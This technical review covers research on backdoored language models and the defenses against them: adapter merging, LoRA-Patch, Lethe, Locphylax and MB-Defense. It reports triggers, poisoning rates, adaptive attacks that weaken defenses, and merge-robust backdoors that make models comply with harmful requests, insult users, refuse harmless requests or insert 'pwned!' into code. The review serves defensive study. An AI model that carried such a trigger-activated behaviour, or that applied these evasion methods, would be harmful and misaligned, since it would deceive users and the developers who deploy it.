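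In 2025, Liu and colleagues avoided the cross terms by placing the factors side by side in larger matrices, whose product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Some backdoors still stopped working after the merge, depending on which weight matrices the two adapters changed. The next table gives the average ASR of three backdoors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: complying with harmful requests, insulting the user, and refusing harmless requests.

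| Matrices the task adapter changes | Backdoor in the same matrices | Backdoor in the feed-forward layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Query, value | 41.8 | 96.2 |
| Query, key | 34.0 | 97.0 |
| Query, key, value | 42.8 | 93.7 |
| All attention matrices | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 61.5 | 95.0 |

When the task adapter changes only attention matrices, each feed-forward matrix in the merged model is W₀ + b, exactly what the attacker trained. When both adapters change the same matrix, the result is W₀ + τ + b, where τ is the task update, and the attacker never trained b to work alongside τ. The last row is less clear-cut because the attacker gave the feed-forward adapter one and a half times the weight of the task adapter. Overlap doesn't always protect the defender, since the backdoor remained almost fully effective when both adapters changed all the attention matrices.

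The averages also combine very different results for individual backdoors. In the query-value merge, the insult backdoor fell to 11% and the refusal backdoor to 14.5%, while the backdoor for harmful requests stayed at 100%. The test for harmful requests counts any reply without a standard refusal as a success, so a general loss of caution raises the success rate, whereas the other two backdoors must produce particular wording.

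Varied answers also helped a backdoor survive. When the attacker trained the model to give the same insult every time, the backdoor almost vanished in merges of matching adapters, at 0.6%. With a different insult for each training example, it reached 27.6%. This fits the earlier result that merging with one clean model nearly eliminated a fixed harmful string.

Merging dilutes the backdoor again when the adapters' weights add up to one. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added a feed-forward backdoor adapter and a task adapter at full weight, and the backdoor's ASR was 91.4%. When each adapter had half weight, ASR fell to 66.6% and task accuracy rose slightly, from 84.9% to 86.7%. A user who stacks two adapters may therefore lose little by averaging them, but the backdoor remains strong.

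### A corrective adapter for a known trigger

In the 2024 study, Liu and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the trigger. They used GPT-3.5 to write ordinary, harmless answers to questions containing the trigger, then trained a LoRA adapter on these answers. They added this adapter to the infected math adapter, using the same rule as in the stacking test, to push responses to triggered inputs toward normal answers.

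With as many benign examples as the attacker had used, the positivity of answers about Biden rose from 31.8 to 48.0, and the share naming Amazon fell from 92.5% to 75%. Measured against a clean adapter, these changes removed 36% of the Biden backdoor's effect and 19% of the Amazon backdoor's. Doubling the data weakened both backdoors further but did not eliminate them. The corrective adapter had a negligible effect on MathQA scores, which ranged from 29.2% to 30.4% with it, compared with 29.3% and 29.9% before.

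The stacking test can serve as a control, although the researchers did not present it as one. A clean coding adapter, trained without regard to the backdoor, raised the positivity of the same infected math adapter to 45.4 and lowered the Amazon rate to 80%. The corrective adapter did only slightly better, at 48.0 and 75%. At the smaller data size, most of its benefit may have come from adding any other update rather than from its examples containing the trigger. The benign answers may also have taught it little, because the base model already answers such questions normally.

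A defense that requires knowing the trigger is seriously limited. Lethe, a later defense, avoids this by training its adapter on clean data. The 2025 version of Liu and colleagues' study replaces the known-trigger experiment with a test of a general-purpose safety adapter. The reasons to expect such an adapter to help come from work on a different problem.

### Merging a fine-tuned model with its aligned starting point

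Developers train most public assistants to refuse harmful requests, a process known as safety alignment. Later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new data is harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, proposed in December 2024 to recover them without any safety data. The defender fine-tunes the aligned model on the new task, then interpolates between the two versions:

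θ = (1 − λ)·θ_aligned + λ·θ_tuned

Since θ_tuned is θ_aligned plus the update τ, the merged weights equal θ_aligned + λτ. For a LoRA adapter, merging is the same as running the adapter at a fraction λ of its strength. Farn and colleagues chose λ by performance on the task's validation data, and found that values around 0.5 to 0.6 worked best for medical questions. Lower values led to more refusals and worse performance on the task.

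They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four tasks, with three random seeds each, and tested it on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. A separate classifier judged whether the model complied. The paper calls the compliance rate ASR, but these requests contain no trigger. The table shows the HEx-PHI results; the aligned model complied with 1.2% of those requests.

| Task | Score: aligned | Score: fine-tuned | Score: merged | Harmful compliance: fine-tuned | Harmful compliance: merged |
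|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Coding | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The merge recovered most of the lost refusals without hurting task performance. On AdvBench, it cut compliance after medical fine-tuning from 30.1% to 0.3%. On the smaller Gemma-2B-it, AdvBench compliance fell only from 4.8% to 4.6%. Task performance held up because the aligned model, unlike the pretrained BERT in Fine-mixing, can already do most of the task, so keeping half of the small gain from fine-tuning is enough.

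On the medical task, SLERP left HEx-PHI compliance at 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for linear merging, even though the two methods should produce almost identical models here because the weights are nearly parallel. Farn and colleagues selected λ separately for each method, so SLERP may have kept more of the update. They also report that compliance rises faster with λ under SLERP, which is unexpected for nearly parallel weights and may reflect a difference in implementation.

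### Safety-aligned partners against triggers

Refusals lost during fine-tuning are easier to restore than a backdoor is to remove. Suppose the aligned model favors refusing a harmful request by 4 logits, and medical fine-tuning, which never rewards compliance, happens to shift the balance by 5. The model then favors complying by 1, but halving the shift makes it favor refusing by 1.5. A backdoor that an attacker trained until it worked reliably might shift the balance by 10, so halving that shift would still leave the model favoring compliance by 1.

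Farn and colleagues did not test this case. They fine-tuned only on benign data and left datasets containing harmful examples to future work. The half-weight merge of 2025 comes close to such a test by accident. Liu and colleagues trained their adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already aligned. Giving the task adapter and the backdoor adapter half weight each therefore produces the same model as stacking them at full weight and interpolating halfway back to the aligned model. The backdoor still had an ASR of 66.6%. (This assumes that the weight multiplies each update once. The merge formula in the paper applies it to both factors, which would shrink the backdoor to a quarter and make its survival more worrying.)

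Liu and colleagues also tested SafetyFinetuning, which Gudipudi and colleagues proposed to make models less toxic. The method trains an adapter on a safety dataset and merges it into a suspect one. Liu and colleagues gave the infected adapter a weight of 0.6 and the safety adapter 0.4, and used a combination of three phrases as the trigger. ASR fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for adapters built for medical questions and from 99.6% to 98.5% for coding adapters.

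Most of the small reduction came from the backdoor that makes the model insult the user, whose output resembles the toxicity that the safety data targets. The idea's limit is clearest for the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, since training a model to refuse more does not train it to stop refusing. Gudipudi and colleagues never claimed to remove backdoors, and Liu and colleagues present the result as an extra check, not a criticism of the method.

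### LoRA-Patch: correcting activations instead of weights

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a trusted model and a suspect adapter, but it leaves the weights of both alone and changes activations, the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in activation space. Huo and colleagues compared a clean math adapter with five backdoored ones, which requires no trigger, and found that the backdoored adapters moved this refusal direction much further from the base model's.

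The method has five steps:

1. Run harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 harmless prompts through the base model, and again through the base model with the suspect adapter. Record the activations at each of the last eight layers.
2. At each layer, subtract the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones. The result is the refusal direction, computed once for each model.
3. Scale the two directions to length one. Call the base model's b and the adapted model's c. The shift is 1 − ⟨b, c⟩, where ⟨b, c⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them.
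4. Remove from c the part that lies along b, o = c − ⟨c, b⟩b, and scale o to length one.
5. Whenever the model generates text, replace each activation h at those layers with h + 1.1·b + 0.6·o.

The last step pushes every activation toward the trusted refusal direction, with a smaller push along the direction in which the adapter has turned its own refusal direction. It does not subtract the shift. The push is the same size for every prompt. It is also the same size for every adapter, because step 4 rescales o to length one regardless of how large the shift was.

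Huo and colleagues trained adapters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 5% of the data poisoned so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Backdoor | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random position | 68.7 | 34.3 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
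| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 77.8 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 70.3 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start | 78.8 | 50.5 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| CTBA | All three phrases together | 74.8 | 31.3 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| MTBA | Any one of the three | 68.7 | 30.3 | 70.7 | 68.7 |
| Mean | | 73.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 |

The patch roughly halved the average success rate and lowered math accuracy by 1.4 points. Three other defenses, which fine-tune on clean data, prune weights, or train the model to keep its layers consistent, left the average success rate between 71.7% and 75.0%. The Sleeper backdoor, which is named after the Sleeper Agents study but is only a jailbreak planted in an adapter, still worked on half of the triggered requests. Huo and colleagues do not report how often a clean adapter complies with the same requests, so the share of backdoor-induced compliance that the patch removed is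 unknown.

Results were weaker for adapters trained on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where the average ASR fell only from 75.4% to 60.4% on Llama-3.1 and from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral-7B. All five backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, so a push toward refusal opposes them directly. The same push seems unlikely to stop an adapter from naming Amazon, and it could worsen a backdoor that triggers refusals.

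The choice of layers affects both ASR and accuracy. On Llama-3-8B with the BadNets backdoor, patching the last eight layers gave an ASR of 22.2% and a GSM8K accuracy of 72.3%. Patching the eight layers before them reduced ASR to 1.0% but also reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero. Patching the last eight layers more strongly lowered ASR to 10.1% and accuracy by six points.

Building the patch on Llama-3-8B took 14.8 seconds and 22.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, excluding the time to load the model. Fine-tuning on clean data took 48.8 seconds. The defender also needs a few hundred prompts, but they don't have to match the adapter's task. Replacing the math problems with generic instructions lowered the Sleeper backdoor's ASR on Llama-3-8B further, from 44.4% to 29.3%.

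A merge would produce one file of changed weights in which the backdoor update is smaller or is opposed by another update. LoRA-Patch leaves the backdoor update at full size and works against its effect while the model runs, so the backdoor returns in full if someone loads the adapter without the patch. Many adapters can share one untouched base model, each with its own small set of vectors. The defender must recompute the vectors for a new stack of adapters, since step 1 measures the combined model.

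An attacker who knows about the defense can weaken it considerably. Huo and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training that keeps the adapter's refusal directions close to the base model's. On Llama-3-8B, the BadNets backdoor then had an ASR of 60.6% after patching, compared with 21.2% without the penalty, and the Sleeper backdoor had 66.7%, compared with 41.4%. Across the five backdoors, the average relative reduction in ASR fell from 55.6% to 21.5%, while math accuracy stayed about the same.

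## November 2024 to 2026: training a clean adapter to merge against the backdoor

Averaging needs partner models that share the suspect model's base and do the same task, and a defender often cannot find any. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues proposed in November 2024 that the defender train a partner instead, by fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on a small clean dataset. The defender then merges the adapter into the suspect model without knowing the trigger. The group later revised the method, renamed it Lethe and published it at USENIX Security 2026. Both versions also add a short text to each prompt.

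### Outsourced fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues designed Lethe for outsourced fine-tuning, in which a user sends a pretrained model and a dataset to a provider for training. The provider might be a cloud service, a contractor or another laboratory, and a malicious one can poison the data, edit the weights or use any training method.

The user still has the base model and the original training data, but Chen and colleagues assume that the user has the resources to train on only a small part of that data, less than 10% in most of their descriptions and 10% by default. The 2024 version assumed only that the defender receives a model from an untrusted third party and has some clean examples of the task.

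### From clean data to a merged model

The method has five steps:

1. Take about 10% of the clean training data. For Emotion, a set of Twitter messages labeled with one of six emotions, this is 1,600 messages.
2. Train a LoRA adapter for the base model θ₀ on these examples and their correct answers.
3. Add the adapter to the base, θ̂ = θ₀ + BA. The result is a complete clean model of the same shape as the suspect one.
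4. Merge θ̂ with the suspect model θ̃ by SLERP.
5. Whenever a user sends a prompt, find its keywords, look up their definitions in WordNet, a lexical database, and add them to the prompt.

For two models from one base, SLERP should give almost the linear average. If τ is the suspect model's update, the merged model is then roughly

θ₀ + (1 − t)·τ + t·BA

Merging multiplies the suspect update, including the backdoor, by 1 − t. Neither paper gives the value of t, which determines how much of the suspect model remains. In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues state only that they kept the default settings of MergeKit, the merging library, when they compared merge rules.

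The fifth step finds keywords with TextRank, an algorithm that needs no training. It treats each word as a point in a network, links words that occur near each other, and repeatedly updates each word's score:

W(Vᵢ) = (1 − d) + d · Σ W(Vⱼ)/L(Vⱼ)

The sum runs over the words Vⱼ that link to Vᵢ, L(Vⱼ) is the number of links leaving Vⱼ, and d is usually 0.85. A word scores highly if high-scoring words link to it. In the message "I feel so relaxed and happy when I'm in the water frankly", the keywords are "relaxed" and "happy". The word "frankly" is one of the attack's two triggers, and the definitions are meant to draw the model's attention away from it.

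The 2024 version used GPT-3.5 instead of a dictionary. It prompted the suspect model for an answer with supporting evidence, then used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the evidence to contradict that answer. When the model gave no useful evidence, as often happened in classification, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations of the keywords.

### What "conflict" means

Chen and colleagues called the clean partner a "conflict model" in 2024. In their example, a model has learned that Steve Jobs founded Apple and that Apple introduced the iPhone, so it infers that Jobs created the iPhone. Changing the first association to "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft" leaves the model uncertain.

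The clean adapter contains nothing like that changed memory. It is trained on ordinary messages with correct labels and without the trigger, and it learns no rule that opposes the backdoor. The two models disagree only when the trigger is present. The suspect model then favors the attacker's answer, while the clean model treats "frankly" as an ordinary word and still favors the true emotion. The corrective adapter that Liu and colleagues trained in March 2024 came closer to opposing the backdoor directly, since its examples paired the trigger with benign answers, but training it required knowing the trigger.

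In *Lethe*, the group replaced the term "conflict" with "knowledge dilution", which describes the merge better. It also made the text added to the prompt neutral. Adding an unrelated sentence about a cup of coffee lowered the accuracy of two backdoored Llama-2 models on Emotion to about 64%, compared with 76% and 77% when the prompt contained definitions.

### A merge that kept the backdoor

In the 2024 paper's most informative experiment, Chen and colleagues merged three pairs of models trained on Emotion data, and the defense failed.

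| Suspect model's training data | Partner's training data | ASR after merging | Clean accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean data, some backdoor data | 10% of the clean data | 8% | 92% |
| Backdoor data only | All clean data | 83% | 92% |
| All backdoor data, 10% of the clean data | Backdoor data only | 100% | 0% |

The first row shows the defense as proposed, which cut ASR from 72% to 8%. In the second row, the partner was an entirely clean model with an ASR of 1%, but the merged model kept most of the backdoor. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which one clean partner weakened every backdoor.

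The averaging formula explains the difference. In the first row, both models can do the task, so averaging weakens only the backdoor. In the second row, one model can do the task and the other has the backdoor, so averaging weakens both equally. Suppose a clean model gives the correct answer a 4-logit lead and the trigger adds 6 logits to the attacker's answer. If both models have that lead, equal averaging keeps it at 4 and cuts the trigger's effect to 3, so the correct answer wins by 1. If the backdoored model has no preference without the trigger, the lead falls to 2 and the attacker's answer wins by 1. Without the trigger, the correct answer still wins by 2, so the merged model is accurate on clean inputs but still backdoored.

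Arora and colleagues always merged models that had learned the same task, so their results correspond to the first row.

In the third row, both models contain the backdoor, which stays at full strength, and only one has learned the task. The accuracy of exactly zero is still hard to explain, because a model that always answers "joy" should be right about joyful messages unless the test set left them out. The results support the claim that merging preserves what the two models share and weakens what only one of them has, which is narrower than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their method can identify and eliminate hidden abilities. If an attacker had also poisoned the defender's 10% sample, both models would share the backdoor and it could survive.

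In the same experiment, the clean partner on its own did slightly better than the merged model, with an ASR of 6% against 8% and an accuracy of 93% against 92%. Merging removed 97% of the suspect model's ASR above the partner's 6%, but the defender could have removed all of it by discarding the suspect model and using the partner alone. A merge is worthwhile only if the provider's training taught the suspect model something that the small clean sample cannot teach. The Emotion task appears too easy to show such a benefit, and none of the tables in *Lethe* gives the partner's scores on their own.

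### How the group tested Lethe

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models, GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used eight attacks. Five target classifiers:

- CBA poisons the training data and requires two trigger words, "instantly" and "frankly".
- BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT edit the weights directly. ROME and MEMIT began as methods for changing facts stored in a model.
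- LWP poisons the early layers, which later fine-tuning changes least.

The other three attacks, AutoPoison, VPI and DTBA, target assistants. VPI makes the model behave as if a hidden instruction followed any prompt on a chosen topic. DTBA spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation, such as a mention of a bank in one turn and a robbery in another.

The eight rival defenses fall into three groups. Wanda deletes weights that contribute little, and Editing overwrites particular associations. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and BEEAR retrain the model. Fine-pruning first removes inactive parts, NAD uses a cleaned copy of the model as a teacher, and BEEAR searches for an internal disturbance that imitates a trigger and trains the model to resist it. Speculative and Cleangen check the model's output against another model during generation. The comparison omits plain averaging and Fine-mixing,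 the two closest methods. Chen and colleagues object that averaging needs several models, which may not be available, but they could still have included it in an experiment.

### What each part contributes

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for the merge and the definitions separately and together. CBA was tested on Emotion and DTBA on conversations.

| Model | CBA: no defense | Merge | Definitions | Both | DTBA: no defense | Merge | Definitions | Both |
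|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9 | 4.7 | 61.9 | 3.6 | 65.0 | 11.0 | 59.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | 98.9 | 13.0 | 86.6 | 8.9 | 71.0 | 5.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama | 99.7 | 8.4 | 84.9 | 4.8 | 54.0 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama-2 | 100.0 | 12.9 | 98.2 | 3.1 | 38.0 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 75.0 | 17.0 | 65.0 | 16.0 |

The merge accounts for nearly all of the defense's effect. Definitions alone hardly affect CBA on Llama-2, but adding them to the merge lowers its ASR from 12.9% to 3.1%, probably because the merge leaves many triggered inputs close to the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the answer. In one DTBA conversation with DeepSeek-R1, the merged model gave the harmful answer until the researchers added definitions of "car" and "steal".

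Chen and colleagues also examined 20 cases in which the definitions failed. In seven, TextRank chose uninformative words such as "really". In five, the dictionary gave the wrong sense, such as defining "get" as a return shot in a racket sport. In the other eight, the definitions were correct but had no effect.

Merging with a single clean partner left an ASR of at most 13% in Lethe's tests against CBA on Emotion, but a mean ASR of about 50% in the averaging experiments of Arora and colleagues on SST-2. Differences in attacks and models may explain some of the gap, and so may the unreported t. The suspect update keeps half its strength at t = ½ but only a fifth at t = 0.8, the same as in an average of five models.

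### Comparing the results with the claims

Chen and colleagues write that Lethe reduced the attack success rate of all classification attacks to below 7%. This holds for the three models in their main comparison, where the highest rate is 6.6%. In the appendix, CBA still succeeds 8.9% of the time and BadEdit 8.4% of the time against GPT-J on the Emotion dataset. With BEEAR, another defense, BadEdit succeeds 4.6% of the time in the same setting.

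Lethe's clearest advantage is against CBA. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on clean data left this attack's success rate at 100% on both Emotion and SST-2, probably because clean examples rarely if ever contain both trigger words. Lethe reduced the rate to 3.1% on Emotion and 6.6% on SST-2, while the best rival results were 14.0% on Emotion, from fine-pruning, and 12.9% on SST-2, from NAD.

Lethe's advantage against DTBA is smaller than the paper's text suggests. Chen and colleagues name Cleangen and BEEAR as the best previous defenses on Llama-2, at 9.0% and what they give as 8.0%, compared with Lethe's 8.0%. But fine-pruning left only 3.5%, with nearly the same accuracy as Lethe (93.5% against 94.0%). On DeepSeek-R1, Cleangen did better than Lethe on both measures, leaving 11% with 91% accuracy, while Lethe left 16% with 85% accuracy. The conversation test set has 100 samples, so gaps of a few points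 are weak evidence either way.

In the test on code, VPI made the models insert a line that prints "pwned!" into their programs. Lethe lowered the ASR from 43% to zero on Llama, from 29% to 4% on Llama-2 and from 10% to zero on DeepSeek-R1. The models solved almost the same share of programming problems after Lethe, but that share was never above 13%, so the test is weak evidence about damage to coding ability.

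#### Lost accuracy under AutoPoison

Chen and colleagues state that Lethe kept the loss in clean accuracy below 3% in almost all cases. The largest exception is DeepSeek-R1 under AutoPoison, where accuracy fell from 93% to 79%.

| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 93% |
| Merge only | 0% | 92% |
| Definitions only | 0% | 84% |
| Both | 0% | 79% |

The merge alone removed a backdoor that rarely worked, with a loss of one point. Adding the definitions lost 13 more points and did not reduce ASR further. A defender cannot know beforehand which prompts the definitions will help, so the merge alone may be the safer choice for a model like this one.

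#### Fine-tuning and edited models

The three weight-editing attacks produced poor classifiers. On SST-2, where guessing would be right about half the time, the edited GPT2-XL models scored 57.9% with ROME and 57.8% with MEMIT. The attacks probably edited models that had little or no training on the task. This does not match the outsourcing scenario, because a user who paid for a sentiment classifier would reject one this inaccurate without looking for a backdoor.

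The next table averages the results of the paper's main comparison for BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT on GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Defense | Emotion ASR | Emotion accuracy | SST-2 ASR | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 72.8 | 98.1 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.4 | 91.8 | 13.3 | 86.5 |
| BEEAR | 8.6 | 72.8 | 9.5 | 82.5 |
| Lethe | 3.0 | 81.8 | 1.0 | 74.7 |

Lethe suppressed the backdoors better, but fine-tuning left much more accurate classifiers, by 10 points on Emotion and 12 on SST-2. Chen and colleagues combine the two measures in a Defense Score:

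DS = 100 × 2 × (1 − ASR) × CDA / (1 − ASR + CDA)

This score is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy (CDA) and the share of attacks that fail. On the averages above, fine-tuning scores higher than Lethe on both datasets, by 89.7 to 88.8 on Emotion and 86.6 to 85.1 on SST-2. Lethe ranks higher in the paper's overall ranking, which also includes attacks such as CBA that fine-tuning cannot remove.

The comparison may be unfair to Lethe because the fine-tuning baseline probably used far more clean data. On Llama-2, fine-tuning on Emotion took 218 to 227 minutes, six to eight times as long as fine-pruning, which also retrains the model but uses 10% of the clean data. A user with that much data and computing time could have trained a good model directly from the base.

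#### SLERP against linear merging

The 2024 version used linear merging because it takes little computation. *Lethe* uses SLERP instead, on the grounds that linear merging was unstable across models. In its comparison on Llama-2, linear merging and SLERP both had a Defense Score of 91.4. Passthrough, which copies whole layers from one model or the other, scored 91.0, and TIES scored 87.4. TIES did worst against DTBA, leaving an ASR of 36.5%, close to the undefended model's 38.0%, and it lowered accuracy to 52.6% in one test on Emotion.

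Individual results for linear merging and SLERP differ by more than their formulas allow for nearly parallel weights. BadEdit on Emotion, for example, has an ASR of 0.9% with linear merging and 5.2% with SLERP. This is probably because the comparison mixes results from different experiments. After rounding, eight of the nine pairs of ASR and accuracy for linear merging are identical to those that Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 for the original Llama. Most of the TIES and passthrough figures also match theirs, while the classification figures for SLERP match Lethe's own Llama-2 results. For DTBA, the SLERP result is 17.0% in this comparison, the same as the 2024 figure for Llama, but 8.0% in the main results for Llama-2. The comparison therefore cannot show whether SLERP is better than linear merging, though the weakness of TIES agrees with what Li and colleagues found for merges with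 a single partner.

### How much clean data and time the method needs

ASR fell as Chen and colleagues raised the share of clean data used to train the partner from 5% to 80%. They kept 10% as the default to limit computation.

Chen and colleagues also considered a defender whose data may be contaminated or missing. They had GPT-5 write 1,600 new examples from five hand-picked ones, then trained the partner on the new examples. Against CBA on Llama-2, ASR was 6.7% and accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 3.1% and 92.9% with the original data. They call these results comparable. The ASR is still low, but the loss of nearly seven points of accuracy is larger than almost all the losses in their main tests.

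Training the partner with LoRA worked about as well as fine-tuning all its weights. For CBA and BadEdit on Emotion, LoRA gave an average ASR of 4.2% and accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 3.3% and 88.0% for full fine-tuning. On Llama-2, Lethe took 19 to 34 minutes to prepare, about as long as fine-pruning and BEEAR, while fine-tuning and NAD took two and a half to almost four hours. Lethe's inference time was similar to that of most other defenses.

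Against CBA on Emotion, Lethe also lowered ASR from 100% to 5.2% on the larger Llama-2-13B and to 1.7% on Llama-3-8B, although accuracy on Llama-3-8B fell from 93.9% to 90.7%. Applying Lethe to Llama-2 models without backdoors changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a user can apply it without first confirming that a backdoor exists, at least on a task like this one.

### An attacker who expects the merge

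Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker trains a clean model like the defender's and subtracts it from the backdoored model before delivering it. They aimed to cancel the partner's contribution. If c is the attacker's clean update and the defender's is almost the same, an equal merge gives

θ₀ + ½(τ − c) + ½c = θ₀ + ½τ

This gives the defender the same result as averaging the original backdoored model with the bare base model. The attack removes the partner's help in favoring the correct answer, but merging still dilutes the backdoor to half its strength. An attacker could instead try to make the backdoor strong enough to survive halving, or design it for merging from the start, as in *Merge Hijacking* (2025).

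The paper's text and table give different results. According to the text, Lethe lowered the ASR of the adaptive CBA attack from 99.70% to 8.59%. The table gives 100% before and 15.3% after, for Llama-2. The 2024 paper resolves the discrepancy:

| Model | Original CBA, no defense | Adaptive CBA, no defense | Original CBA, defended | Adaptive CBA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.7 | 70.7 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
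| GPT2-XL | 74.9 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| Llama-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| GPT-J | 98.9 | 87.1 | 11.2 | 9.9 |

The numbers in the text are for the original Llama, and 99.70% is the attack success rate of the ordinary attack. The adaptive attack succeeded 70.7% of the time before any defense, so the actual reduction on that model was from 70.7% to 8.6%.

The table in *Lethe* also appears to reuse the 2024 result for Llama-2, since the ASR and accuracy both match after rounding. If so, the 15.3% comes from the older method, which used linear merging and GPT-3.5 evidence. The adaptive attack's gain is then four points over that method's 11.3%, compared with twelve points over Lethe's own 3.1%. The largest increase in the 2024 results was on GPT2-XL, where ASR rose from 3.6% to 13.1%.

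In a separate adaptive attack, the attacker knows the dictionary, works out which definitions the defender will add, and places the trigger in them. Against this attack, Lethe left an ASR of 13.5% on Llama-2.

### Planting a known backdoor and then removing it

Two related defenses merge a suspect model's internal responses to different triggers instead of merging its weights with another model's. Both train the suspect model directly, first planting the defender's own backdoor, which makes the model treat the unknown trigger and the defender's known triggers alike. They then train the model to answer normally when a known trigger appears.

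*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Locphylax. The defender has the suspect model and a clean part of its training data. In the injection stage, the defender trains the model on clean examples and on examples with two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both paired with the harmless reply "What can I say". An extra penalty makes the final-layer activations for the two triggers more similar. In the recovery stage, the defender trains the model to answer correctly when inputs contain those triggers.

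The method depends on the unknown backdoor changing along with the planted ones. Lin and colleagues examined a Qwen2.5 model in which the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made answers begin with "Aha". After injection, triggered inputs of all three kinds lay close together in a two-dimensional plot of the final layer but showed no clear pattern in the middle layers. The researchers propose that the strong training signal for the new reply overwrites the attacker's output. The plot is only weak evidence for this, because such projections can distort distances.

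They then tested three kinds of trigger on SST-2. The table gives the average ASR.

| Model | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.3 | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

Accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 95.4% with Locphylax. In the version published in July 2026, Lin and colleagues report an average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", which is the average of the three SST-2 figures in the last column. Fine-mixing was the best of the other defenses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it beat Locphylax against the long trigger on Mistral-7B, with an ASR of 4.2% versus 7.8%. On Llama-3-8B, the best of the other defenses was PDB, which adds defensive backdoors to the training set and left an average ASR of 18.1%.

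MB-Defense, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose, starts earlier. Here the attacker has poisoned a dataset and the defender trains the model on it, so the method suits someone who uses public data but not someone who receives a finished model. Before training, the defender replaces 4% of the data with examples that pair four short triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", with strings of random words. After instruction tuning, the defender continues training on 128 clean examples and copies of them that contain the planted triggers. The loss is

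L = CE(x, y) − λ · log σ(π(y|x_d) / π(y_d|x_d))

CE(x, y) is the usual training error on a clean instruction x with answer y. The instruction x_d is x with a planted trigger, y_d is the random-word answer, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and σ is the logistic function. The second term, with λ set to 0.1, rewards the model for preferring the clean answer when the trigger is present.

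Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the data to make models insult the user, using a rare token, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or GPT-4o's writing style as the trigger. MB-Defense lowered ASR on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B from between 48.6% and 96.3% to at most 0.9%. Fine-mixing removed the writing-style backdoor almost completely but left the sentence-structure backdoor with an ASR of 80.3% on Llama-2-7B and 59.6% on Qwen3-8B. After MB-Defense, GPT-4o judged 76.6% to 81.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to ordinary instructions acceptable, compared with 85.3% to 87.6% after Fine-mixing and 90.4% for a model trained on unpoisoned data. Neither Kim and Lee nor Lin and colleagues compared their method with Lethe or plain averaging.

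## August 2024 to 2026: backdoors built for merging, and the defenses proposed in reply

Most attackers in the experiments so far did not prepare their backdoors for a merge. The adaptive attack on Lethe did, but only for one particular partner. From August 2024, researchers built backdoors that work after a merge even when the attacker knows nothing about the other models or the merge rule. In these studies, a developer merges models to combine skills such as coding and translation, and any protection against backdoors is a side effect.

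Dilution protects this developer only if a backdoor weakens as its share of the merged weights shrinks, and only if models that show no backdoor on their own do not produce one when merged. Attacks have now broken both assumptions.

### Ordinary backdoors fade in a merge

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) first tested existing backdoor attacks on merged image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Each contributor fine-tunes the image half of CLIP on one task, such as recognizing traffic signs or car models, and the developer adds the updates to the shared base. The attacks succeeded on nearly every triggered image in the attacker's own model, but on fewer than 20% after merging.

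The researchers attribute the fall to the small weight each update gets in a merge. Task arithmetic, a common merge rule, multiplies every update by a constant, 0.3 in their setup. They varied the backdoored update's weight and examined the model's features, the vector it computes for an image before choosing a class. At a weight of 1, the features of triggered images formed a compact cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the weight fell toward zero, the features spread out according to the images' actual content.

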